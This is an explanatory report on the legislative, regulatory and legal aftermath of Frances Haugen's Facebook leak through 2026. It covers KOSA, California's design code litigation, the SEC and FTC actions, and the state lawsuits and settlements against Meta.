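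The *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, called the bill a "pale imitation" of accountability. Five weeks later, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced KOSA by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Just before the midterm election recess, Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass KOSA, and Paul objected again. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on 9 October that the two chambers remained split, although committee staff from both had met.

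Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the other's text. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass one of them before its term ends in early January. It would be the third time KOSA has lapsed at the end of a Congress.

The leak is a good explanation of why the bill exists, but it probably wouldn't have kept the bill alive this long. Parents did much to keep it alive. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after being bullied online, told The Record that she had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet lawmakers. Parents like her also played a pivotal part in the House negotiations of 2026.

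### A duty of care and free speech

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against specified harms. KOSA would require platforms to design their products with reasonable care to mitigate a list of harms to minors. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the Senate's list includes eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use, while the House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception.

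The House list leaves out the harms that made the Instagram research famous. If a company's own study found that its recommendations were showing weight-loss videos to girls with eating disorders, a regulator could argue under the Senate bill that leaving the recommendations unchanged broke the law, but would have trouble even starting a case under the House bill because eating disorders are not on its list.

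Supporters consider this an ordinary requirement, because manufacturers already have to take reasonable care that their products don't injure people, and Facebook's researchers had told the company about possible injuries. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, complained in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) that the companies wanted no duty to design against harms they knew about from "their own internal documents." Blumenthal maintains that KOSA concerns design and is neutral about content. According to CT Mirror (2026), the bill would let children or parents switch off features including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, and algorithmic recommendations.

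Critics object that a harm such as depression can't be separated so neatly from what people read and watch. In a July 2024 speech, printed in the Congressional Record under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), Paul accepted that the bill's sponsors wanted to protect children but called the duty unprecedented and warned of unintended consequences. To avoid large fines, a company might remove a recovered anorexic's advice along with posts that encourage anorexia, since telling them apart is expensive and removing too much brings no fine. Some LGBTQ+ groups fear the same for material that helps gay teenagers, though others dropped their opposition after the sponsors revised the bill. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has no official position on KOSA, told The Record that what counts as reasonable could also change with each administration.

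The strength of the objection depends on the feature being regulated. Blumenthal's defense works well for autoplay, because a rule against it applies equally to a cooking video and a video about self-harm. It works badly for recommendations, because a company can't stop its software from promoting eating disorders without deciding which posts promote them, and the government would then be penalizing a judgment about speech. KOSA covers both kinds of feature. Its list of harms is more definite than the wording that caused California problems in court, but a judge could still find that the duty regulates content too heavily. The House leaders therefore have a real constitutional argument, whatever else may have influenced them.

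### Checking ages

Any law that protects only minors raises the question of how a website knows who is a minor, and the House and Senate used to disagree about this. The House preferred an actual knowledge standard, under which a platform has special duties only toward users it knows are children. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, told The Record that this standard had let companies illegally collect data on children under 13 who claimed to be older. In 2026 House negotiators accepted a constructive knowledge standard, which also covers users a company ought to know are children.

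That closes the loophole, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the House bill would push platforms into age checks even though it doesn't explicitly require them. Roll Call quoted his reasoning that a company that might later be liable for failing to recognize a teenager will want evidence of age beforehand. It may ask everyone, including adults, for a driver's license or a face scan. The law would then create a large collection of identity documents that thieves could steal, and make it harder for people to read or write anonymously.

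The best reply is that not every method is so intrusive. Platforms already estimate their users' ages from their behavior, partly to sell advertising, and a site can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children. In 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify ages. That ruling gives KOSA's supporters only limited help, because turning minors away from Instagram, unlike turning them away from a pornography site, would deprive them of material they have a right to see.

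### State laws as a bargaining chip

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The House committee's original bill would have overridden many state laws on children's safety. Preemption appeals to companies because it would give them a single national rule. A small app developer can hardly follow 50 different rules, some of which may conflict. Opponents answer that it is the states that have acted. If Congress replaced strong state laws with a weak federal one, children could be less protected than if it had done nothing.

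Guthrie and Pallone settled most of this in June 2026 by letting states pass stricter laws. Pallone called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, still thought companies could use the House bill to get cases thrown out of court, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Her worry still partly applies, because even where a federal law doesn't override a state's, a company can tell a jury that it followed the federal standard of reasonable policies and so behaved reasonably.

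On 10 June, Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn was working on the compromise with the White House. Two weeks later, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported resistance among lawmakers, advocates and some administration officials, and said that the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to put their own online safety measures into the annual defense bill.

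So a bill that began with leaked research about Instagram had become something to trade for exempting AI companies from state regulation. Popular bills get used this way because their wide support can help pass less popular ones, but each addition brings new opponents.

### Lobbyists and the calendar

Meta disclosed spending about $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021 and about $24 million in 2024, the year the House let KOSA die. These totals cover every subject the company lobbied on, so they don't show how much it spent against KOSA. In March 2026, Roll Call photographed Zuckerberg after a meeting in the office of Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who decides whether the bill gets floor time. The photograph is evidence of access, but we don't know what the two men discussed.

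In 2024 the Senate passed KOSA 91–3 despite opposition from part of the technology industry. Snap, X and Microsoft endorsed the bill before the vote. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Netflix, told Roll Call that the Senate bill was a "disastrous censorship regime" and that the House bill was an improvement but still failed the First Amendment. An unnamed industry source preferred the House standard because companies were used to it. It is reasonable to conclude that lobbying helped to harden House leaders' opposition to the duty of care. But not every opponent should be treated as speaking for Meta, because civil liberties groups that often fight the company over privacy have made the same free-speech case since the beginning.

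Limited Senate time is one of the most effective obstacles to KOSA. The bill has about 75 cosponsors, well over the 60 votes needed to end debate, so Paul can't defeat it alone, but he can make the majority leader spend days on it that would otherwise go to government funding or nominations. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposes the duty of care, told The Record that with so few days left before the election, even passing the bill through the Senate again would be a struggle. Slow procedure is defensible because a senator who thinks a bill violates the Constitution should be able to insist on a debate. In 2024, that debate took about a week once Schumer decided to hold it. KOSA's longer delays came from leaders who disliked the text or put other business first.

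Of the five links, belief and attention held, and a body with the power to act took the matter up within 22 days, but the next link failed. Majorities in both chambers have now voted for a bill called the Kids Online Safety Act, but they did so in different Congresses and for different texts, and no company is yet bound by any of them.

### California's quick statute

California's legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 15 September 2022, a year and two days after the Journal's first article. The leak may have helped, but the idea came from a British code finished before the Journal published anything. Courthouse News noted that California modeled its law on that code.

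Judge Milan Smith (2026) summarized the act's requirements in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. It applies to businesses above a certain size whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. These businesses must either estimate the ages of their young users or give every user the protections meant for children. The act also restricts what they can do with a child's data and forbids "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices such as giving up their privacy. Penalties run up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation, or $2.5 billion if it affects a million children, and up to $7,500 per child for an intentional one.

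One requirement of the California act came close to the subject of the leak. A company had to write an assessment of how its service might harm children, make a plan to reduce the risks, and give the assessment to the state attorney general on request. Facebook's researchers had voluntarily written similar warnings, but outsiders saw them only because Haugen photographed her screen. Of the act's requirements, this one fared worst in court.

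NetChoice sued in December 2022. It argued that the act turned companies into censors for the state, conflicted with federal law, and forced websites to reveal private internal communications. In September 2023, two years after the first article, federal district judge Beth Labson Freeman found that NetChoice was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked enforcement of the whole act while the case continued.

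The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed the order in August 2024. It kept the block on the risk assessments because they made companies give opinions about which material might harm children and then reduce children's exposure to it. The court considered this a regulation of speech that was probably unconstitutional. It sent most of the rest back to Freeman because of a Supreme Court ruling from that July, *Moody v. NetChoice*. A company that challenges a law "on its face" is trying to void it for everybody, not only for itself. After *Moody*, it must survey everything the law covers and show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the legitimate ones.

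California could then have begun enforcing the surviving parts, but according to *Netchoice v. AG California* (2025), it agreed to wait until 5 April 2025 while Freeman considered a new request from NetChoice. On 13 March 2025 she blocked the whole act again. This time she reasoned that companies could not tell whether children were "likely to access" a service without looking at its content. In her view, that made every part of the act a regulation of content, which has to pass the most demanding constitutional test, and California had not shown that the act was narrow enough to pass it.

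Smith and two colleagues disagreed a year later, on 12 March 2026. They reasoned that the act can cover a company because its audience data shows many children, whatever it publishes. The state had cited ride-hailing apps, ticket sellers and payment services as examples. NetChoice had talked almost entirely about companies that publish content, so it had not made the broad survey that *Moody* requires. The judges also lifted the block on the age-estimation requirement, because they saw nothing in it that plainly restricted content and Freeman had not addressed the state's evidence that some methods need no extra data.

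The court kept the block on the dark-patterns rule and on four restrictions on the use of data because the wording was too vague. Several of these depend on whether a practice is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The state offered clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser, but the court asked whether lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings would count too. A service with millions of young users might break the law whenever one of them felt bad enough. California had also borrowed the phrase "best interests" of children from family law, where a judge studies one particular child's circumstances, which a company can't do for every child who might open an app.

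KOSA faces the same drafting problem. Legislators want a broad standard because companies invent new features faster than laws can address them, but a broader standard makes it harder for companies to know what they must do and easier for a court to strike the law down. A narrower California law, which restricts personalized feeds for minors, has done better so far. Ariel Fox Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, counts it as largely upheld by the same court in September 2025. Johnson is a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the design code, so she is not a neutral source.

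The Ninth Circuit's ruling took formal effect on 3 April 2026, more than four and a half years after the first article. According to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), companies must now estimate ages, set children's accounts to high privacy by default, write their terms in language that children can follow, show children when a parent is tracking them, and limit the collection of precise location data. The paper also lists a duty for companies to enforce their own published policies, but that is doubtful because Freeman had blocked it separately and the state's appeal did not cover it.

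Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice says that five of the six substantive provisions it challenged remain blocked. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), from a privacy group that supported the state, called the decision a rebuke. Both claims can be true because NetChoice counts only the provisions it challenged individually in its second request for an injunction, and those did not include the privacy defaults or the limits on location data. NetChoice could still renew its challenge before Freeman, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), which noted that the state had agreed to pause enforcement the last time this happened. The claims that Section 230 and the federal law on children's privacy override the act also remain open, although Freeman found them unlikely to succeed, partly because neither side had argued them in enough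 detail.

California's law, signed in September 2022, did not bind companies in practice for 42 months, and its risk assessment requirements still do not. About half of the delay came from the legislature, which gave companies until July 2024 to prepare, and the rest came from litigation.

### The federal laws that did pass

Congress has passed at least three narrower laws on children and the internet since the leak. A spending bill passed in December 2022 included the Children and Media Research Advancement Act, which authorizes federal research on how technology and media affect children. Senators first proposed the act in 2018, before Haugen's leak, and it requires nothing of companies.

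The REPORT Act followed in May 2024. It requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to a national clearinghouse, and to preserve the evidence for a year. Blackburn wrote it with Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat. Her role loosely links the act to the Facebook hearings, but it deals with sexual crimes, not the effects that Instagram's researchers had studied.

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, five days after KOSA's sponsors reintroduced their bill. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after the victim asks. Its supporters often told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her in 2023, and nothing in the act's history suggests that the Facebook documents contributed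 to it.

Free-speech groups also objected to the Take It Down Act, arguing that platforms would delete lawful pictures to meet the removal deadline, but the House passed it 409–2. It probably helped that the act, unlike KOSA's duty of care, specifies a particular kind of image and a deadline, so companies know what they have to do and members of Congress know what they are voting to forbid.

A bill to extend the federal law on children's privacy to teenagers has come closer to becoming law than KOSA in the current Congress. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it passed the Senate without objection in March 2026. By the summer it too had stalled in the House, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

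## The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could already punish companies for deception, so neither needed a new law to act on a leak. Neither is publicly known to have imposed any sanction on Facebook because of Haugen's documents, though the FTC had fined the company $5 billion after an earlier leak.

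### Why Haugen's lawyers chose the SEC

Haugen reported to the SEC, a stock market regulator, that Instagram makes some girls feel worse about their bodies. One reason she went there was protection, since she had photographed thousands of confidential documents. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, forbids companies to retaliate against people who report wrongdoing to the SEC. It also entitles them to a reward if their information leads to a successful case. According to Just Security, whistleblowers' complaints had led to $2.7 billion in sanctions by 2020, and whistleblowers had received $500 million. The SEC can also pass a complaint to the Justice Department or to state attorneys general.

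The other reason was jurisdiction. No federal law required Facebook to make Instagram good for teenagers, but a company that sells shares to the public is, as Haugen's lawyers put it, "required to not lie to its investors" (Denzer, in *Facebook (FB) whistleblower Frances Haugen has filed multiple complaints with the SEC*). The lawyers therefore presented each finding as evidence of a gap between what Facebook had told people and what it knew.

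A securities case can succeed only if the misleading statement is also material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In the complaint about teenagers, the lawyers gave three reasons why Facebook's statements were material. Parents and teenagers who knew the truth might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. Some investors would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares, and others would avoid them for fear of a regulatory crackdown.

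Haugen had filed at least eight complaints by early October 2021, when *60 Minutes* published them. The table follows Just Security's account of them.

| Subject | What Facebook had said | What Haugen alleged it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Zuckerberg told Congress he didn't believe the platforms harmed children | Girls told its researchers that Instagram worsened body image, eating problems and suicidal thoughts |
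| Attack on the US Capitol, January 2021 | It removed posts and accounts that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1% of violent speech |
| Ethnic violence abroad | It was correcting its failures in Myanmar | It lacked the language skills to moderate posts in many countries |
| Prominent users | Its rules applied to everyone | It reviewed less than 10% of the content linked to accounts in cross-check |
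| News Feed ranking | The 2018 change put friends and family first | Dropping the new formula would cut misinformation by 30–50% |
| Human trafficking | It did not allow trafficking and removed it | Its staff had found people using the platform to arrange domestic servitude |
| Size of the audience | Advertisers got the reach they paid for | It counted some people more than once because they had several accounts |
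| Hate speech | It proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified | It removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech |

In February 2022, Frances Haugen filed two more complaints with the SEC, about misinformation on climate change and COVID-19, according to The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19 misinformation*.

Some of the complaints were stronger than others. Both hate speech figures could be true. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, finding 38 of those before anyone reports them, it can claim a 95% success rate while 96% of the hateful posts stay up. That claim is misleading but harder to prosecute than a false number. The complaint about teenagers, as Just Security describes it, presented percentages as applying to all teenage girls on Instagram, although the researchers had put those questions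 only to girls who already had the problem.

The complaint about audience size looks most like an ordinary securities case. Nearly all of Facebook's revenue came from advertising, so investors would want to know if it was overcharging advertisers. But the complaint had little to do with the harms that had alarmed parents and senators.

Just Security suggested in October 2021 that Facebook might have more to fear from the SEC than from Congress. More than five years after the first article, no SEC enforcement action over these complaints is public. The SEC had to review them, but it could decide whether to investigate and how long to take. It normally keeps such work confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it never investigated or investigated and found the case too weak.

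The legal theory that Facebook had misled investors was workable. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. But a similar result from Haugen's complaint would probably have led to a fine and more candid statements to investors without changing Instagram.

### How Cambridge Analytica led to a $5 billion penalty

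In that case, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, misused Facebook users' data. A researcher had built a personality quiz that ran on Facebook and collected data on as many as 87 million users, most of whom had never taken it but had a friend who did. The firm obtained the data from him and used it to profile voters. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the firm, described this to newspapers. In July 2019, 16 months later, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion.

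The FTC could move that fast because Facebook was already under a consent order, an enforceable settlement that binds a company's future conduct. In 2011 the FTC had accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing. The 2012 order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy protections and required it to run a privacy program. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, later noted that Facebook had also given up its right to challenge the order's validity.

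Without such an order, the FTC has much further to go. Its own guide to its powers, which the FTC (2025) keeps on its website, sets out the route for a company that contests a charge of deception:

1. The FTC investigates and issues a complaint.
2. An administrative law judge holds a trial and issues an initial decision.
3. The company can appeal to the FTC's commissioners, and then to a federal court.
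4. If the company loses, it has to obey an order to stop the practice.
5. If it later breaks that order, a court can fine it for each violation.

A company can therefore deceive the public once without facing a civil penalty, unless it has also broken a more specific rule. But Facebook was already under the 2012 order before Wylie came forward, so the FTC had to show only that the company had broken its written promises. Each violation could bring a fine, and tens of millions of users were affected, so Facebook had good reason to settle.

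According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the 2019 complaint covered more than Cambridge Analytica. It alleged that Facebook had let many app developers keep collecting data on users' friends after promising to end the practice, and had been more lenient with developers who earned it a lot of money. It also alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers for advertising after collecting them for a security feature.

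The settlement replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one, which took effect in April 2020, 25 months after the leak. Facebook now had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before releasing it, and to pay an independent assessor to check its privacy program. Two commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it was too weak to deter the company.

The Cambridge Analytica leak led to binding action, but the FTC took more than a year, even though the slowest part of the process had happened years before the leak.

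### What the FTC did after Haugen's leak

On 27 October 2021, 44 days after the first article, Reuters' *U.S Federal Trade Commission examining Facebook disclosures* (2021) relayed a Journal report that FTC officials were checking whether the research in Haugen's documents showed a breach of the 2019 settlement. They had reportedly also been in touch with Haugen's lawyers (The Week's *FTC reportedly investigating whether Facebook violated 2019 settlement*). The FTC declined to comment. It usually keeps investigations secret, and no finding from this one is public.

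The consent order was much less useful this time because it covered privacy. Facebook could keep quiet about its body image research without breaking its promise to be honest about who could see users' data. To punish the company for misleading parents about mental health, the FTC would probably have had to start a new case, as it would against a company it had never dealt with.

On 3 May 2023, almost 20 months after the first article, the FTC proposed to tighten the 2020 order. The changes would bar Meta from making money from data on users under 18, even after they became adults. Meta could use the data only to provide its services or keep them secure. Under the proposal, Meta also could not release any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. The limit on releases might have been the harsher restriction, because Meta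 changes its apps constantly.

It would be natural to credit Haugen with a proposal about teenagers that came after her leak, but the published evidence came from elsewhere. The FTC (2023) gave three main grounds:

- The independent assessor had found serious weaknesses in the company's privacy program. The assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021, before Haugen left Facebook.
- Some app developers had kept access to users' data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut them off.
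- Between 2017 and 2019, children using Messenger Kids, a chat app for under-13s, could sometimes talk in groups with people their parents had not approved.

The assessor had the job only because of the settlement over Cambridge Analytica, so the evidence behind the proposal can be traced more to Wylie's leak than to Haugen's. Haugen's leak may have made the commissioners more eager to protect teenagers, but nothing in the FTC's announcement shows that it did.

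All three commissioners voted to open the proceeding, but one, Alvaro Bedoya, had doubts about its legal basis. He wrote that the FTC had to connect the original order and the later violations to the new restrictions. As Courthouse News reported, he noted that Facebook had fixed the Messenger Kids errors before the 2020 order. An error that let children chat with strangers is also a weak argument for a ban on using teenagers' data to choose advertisements.

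### Meta's challenge in court

The FTC gave Meta 30 days to respond. After several extensions, Meta answered 11 months later, and by then it was fighting the proposal in two court cases.

Meta argued in court that the Federal Trade Commission's proceeding against it was unconstitutional. In March 2024, the D.C. Circuit refused to halt the proceeding while Meta appealed, holding that none of the company's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed (Mehrotra, 2024).

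The other case delayed the FTC far more. It concerned the form of the 2020 settlement, which consisted of a short court order dealing with the $5 billion and an attachment containing the privacy rules. The FTC then issued those rules as its own order. Meta said the attachment was part of the court's order, so the FTC could not rewrite it alone. Timothy Kelly, the judge who had approved the settlement, disagreed in November 2023, but the D.C. Circuit overruled him on 16 May 2025. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Randolph (2025) wrote for the appeals court that Kelly's own 2020 opinion had treated the privacy rules as part of the court order. Kelly therefore had to consider Meta's objections, which the appeals court did not decide.

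The FTC paused its proceeding on 30 July 2025. On 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing to a federal judge that the court alone had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The ban on profiting from minors' data is not in force, three and a half years after the FTC proposed it.

Meta has a reasonable argument against letting the FTC reopen settlements. At a hearing in November 2024, the appeal judges asked why any company would settle with the FTC if the agency could later change the deal (Law360's *USA v. Facebook, Inc* (2023)). If companies stopped settling, the FTC would have fewer orders in place when the next leak came. The FTC answers that federal law lets it modify an order when circumstances change or the public interest requires it, and that Facebook agreed in its first settlement that the FTC could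 alter the order like any other. Without that power, a company that settled one scandal would keep the same terms however much its products changed.

In *AI 2027*, the White House also tightens an existing agreement, which takes weeks because OpenBrain consents. Meta objected, and it had the money and legal arguments to keep the FTC in court for years.

### The New Mexico judgment

The Cambridge Analytica scandal cost Meta far more in a state court. New Mexico's attorney general sued in 2021, accusing the company of lying to Facebook users about who could get their data and how it handled harmful posts. After a two-week trial, a Santa Fe jury found on 25 September 2026 that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. The state had won a separate child safety case against the company that spring.

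Jurors counted more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law in New Mexico, which has about two million people. They counted one violation for each user or resident in a misleading statement's audience, which averaged about 1.7 million. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew found that the law supported penalties totaling more than $219 billion but reduced them to $25 billion, a little under $600 per violation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). The state had asked for $35–40 billion, and Meta had proposed a cap of $3.45 billion.

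The penalty is five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country. Six other states had settled their own Cambridge Analytica suits in August for a total of $459.2 million, as part of a larger deal over teenagers' mental health.

However, the jury decided that the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, according to Fortune's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026). Haugen's SEC complaint about hate speech made a similar accusation. The law and the evidence were different, but the verdict suggests that this kind of accusation is harder to prove than one about false promises on data.

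Meta said it would appeal and called the lawsuit an attempt to tax speech. It had argued that the state never proved that any consumer was misled. The Constitution limits excessive fines, but Daryl Lim, an associate dean at Penn State's law school, said that because of how New Mexico's law is written, the size of the penalty would not automatically make it invalid. The order came eight years and seven months after Wylie's disclosures, and legal experts expect a long fight, so the state may not receive the money for years. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, noted that Meta is worth nearly $2 trillion and expected it to keep appealing such cases and "drag them out".

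## State lawsuits and the trials of 2026

On 26 August 2026, four years and eleven months after the first article, state attorneys general obtained a federal court order requiring Meta to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Congress and the federal agencies had not secured such changes. Meta had agreed to the order's terms eight days into a trial. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had already found against the company that March.

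### From investigation to trial

On 18 November 2021, 66 days after the first article, attorneys general from both parties announced a nationwide investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led it, Ortutay reported for the Associated Press. The attorneys general were looking for violations of consumer protection law, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Co-Leads Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021).

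State attorneys general didn't have to wait for new legislation, because every state already had a law against deceiving consumers. They can also usually demand documents from a company before deciding whether to sue. Facebook could refuse the senators who asked for its research in August 2021, but a court can enforce an attorney general's formal demand.

The investigation lasted 23 months. On 24 October 2023, 33 attorneys general jointly sued Meta in a federal court in California, and others sued separately the same day. The California Attorney General said that the federal and state complaints both resulted from the 2021 investigation. The federal suit accused Meta of designing its apps to make children and teenagers use them compulsively and of misleading the public about the risks. It also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which would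 violate the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law that states can also enforce.

Meta tried repeatedly to end the case before a trial. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims about design features, but she let the claims about deception go ahead. Meta then asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. The judge refused in June 2026. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), she found real disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13. She also ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements to notify parents and get their consent.

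Meta made its last attempt to stop the trial days before it began. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that a court dismissed Meta's appeal, which relied on Section 230, and refused to stop the trial. By then the lawsuit had lasted 34 months, more than half the time since the first Facebook Files article.

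### How a deception case works

Consumer protection laws generally forbid a business to mislead its customers about something that matters to them. A state has to show what the company told people and why that was misleading. Internal research helps show why it was misleading. It also shows what the company knew, which can help prove that it misled people deliberately rather than by mistake. In *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, Bansal (2026) quotes the law professor Benjamin Zipursky, who explains that the states would argue that Meta told families its product was safe while its own records showed it knew the product was addictive and could cause mental health problems.

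The small sample behind the body image slide is therefore a weaker defense in court than in a scientific argument. Meta can argue more convincingly that no company publishes every unfavorable survey, and that a weak result may not be worth telling customers about. That argument is easy to make if the company said nothing publicly about a small study, but harder if an executive was asked in public about teenagers' mental health and mentioned only the favorable findings.

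Deception claims also avoid most of the trouble with Section 230, because when the head of Instagram praises a safety feature, the words are Meta's, not a user's. Design claims are more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, especially those about recommendations, because Meta can argue that choosing among other people's posts is what publishers do. Bansal reports that the states planned to present evidence about how the apps worked and what Meta knew, and to avoid discussing particular posts.

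These laws also carry penalties for each violation, and a company with millions of young users can commit many. Meta said it could face up to $1.4 trillion in the Oakland case. A court was unlikely to award that much, but the possible size of an award gave Meta a reason to settle even if it expected to win on most points.

### The verdicts of March 2026

New Mexico sued Meta on its own in December 2023 and reached a jury first. Its investigators had set up accounts in which they posed as children, and adults sent them sexual messages and pictures. The state accused Meta of assuring families that its apps were safe when it knew predators were using them to find children. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations.

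In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm to young people in New Mexico. Bansal puts the combined total at $942 million, or about $450 per state resident.

In the Los Angeles case, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood sued both companies over her mental health. She had to persuade the jury that the apps had helped to cause her problems. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. According to Good Morning America's *Teen safety updates coming to Facebook, Instagram, Messenger* (2026), YouTube's share was $1.8 million, which leaves $4.2 million for Meta. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued in a statement that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

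That is a serious objection to an individual's claim. Even someone who is sure that Instagram harms some girls may doubt that anyone can tell whether it harmed a particular girl, since her family, her school and other apps could also have affected her. The jury decided that it could tell. Suing over deception gave the states a large advantage because they did not have to prove harm to a particular girl.

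The sum is trivial for Meta, but the case was a test for thousands of others. Bansal counts 3,137 cases before Gonzalez Rogers alone, brought by families, school districts, states and Native American tribes, and thousands more are before a California state court. If each of the 3,137 cost Meta $4.2 million, the total would be about $13 billion, though many of the plaintiffs would lose or settle for less. In May 2026 Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube paid a Kentucky school district a total of $27 million, including $9 million from Meta, to avoid what would have been the first of the federal trials.

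### Eight days in Oakland

The states' case therefore became the first of the federal group to reach a jury when it opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented claims under their own consumer protection laws, and the court was also to decide the COPPA claims of 29 states. The eight jurors had only an advisory role, and Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision. She expected the trial to run until about early October.

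The states called former Meta employees, including Arturo Béjar, as witnesses, and on 25 August they questioned Mosseri, the head of Instagram. According to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), they accused him of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, when very few teenagers used it. He was due back in court the next morning, but the two sides had settled by then.

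Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* gives much of the credit to the states' trial lawyers, who changed their strategy in the middle of the trial. The lawyers may well have led Meta to settle sooner. But the settlement fixes payments to dozens of states and sets the hours when phones may sound notifications, and lawyers could hardly have drafted all of that in a week. More likely, negotiations were already under way and the trial helped to finish them.

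Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on 26 August, within hours of receiving it. The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* quotes her finding that it was "fair, reasonable, and equitable". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) was issued earlier that day, so it describes the settlement as a proposal that still needed the court's approval. The approved version is a consent judgment. It binds Meta as a court order does, and it took effect within days, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

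The judgment records that Meta denies the allegations and any liability, and nobody can use the deal as an admission in another case. Because the trial stopped early, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Meta had deceived the public in these states.

### How many states

Reports of the case give at least seven different numbers of states or attorneys general. Most of them are correct but count different things.

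| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4 | States that presented their own consumer protection claims at the Oakland trial |
| 29 | States with COPPA claims in that trial |
| 33 | Attorneys general who filed the joint federal suit in October 2023 |
| 42 | All the attorneys general who sued Meta that day |
| 47 | States in the main settlement |
| 51 | Attorneys general in the main settlement: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
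| 52 | The same group with Texas |

The figure of 42 comes from the Minnesota Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* (2023), which mentions the joint suit, brought by 33 states, and eight more suits in state courts. Florida, which filed its own federal suit, brings the total from 41 to 42. Some states later left the joint suit. Georgia, for example, was one of the original 33, as the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Joins Bipartisan Coalition in Filing Suit Against Meta* (2023) shows. It was not among the 29 at the end, but it still joined the settlement.

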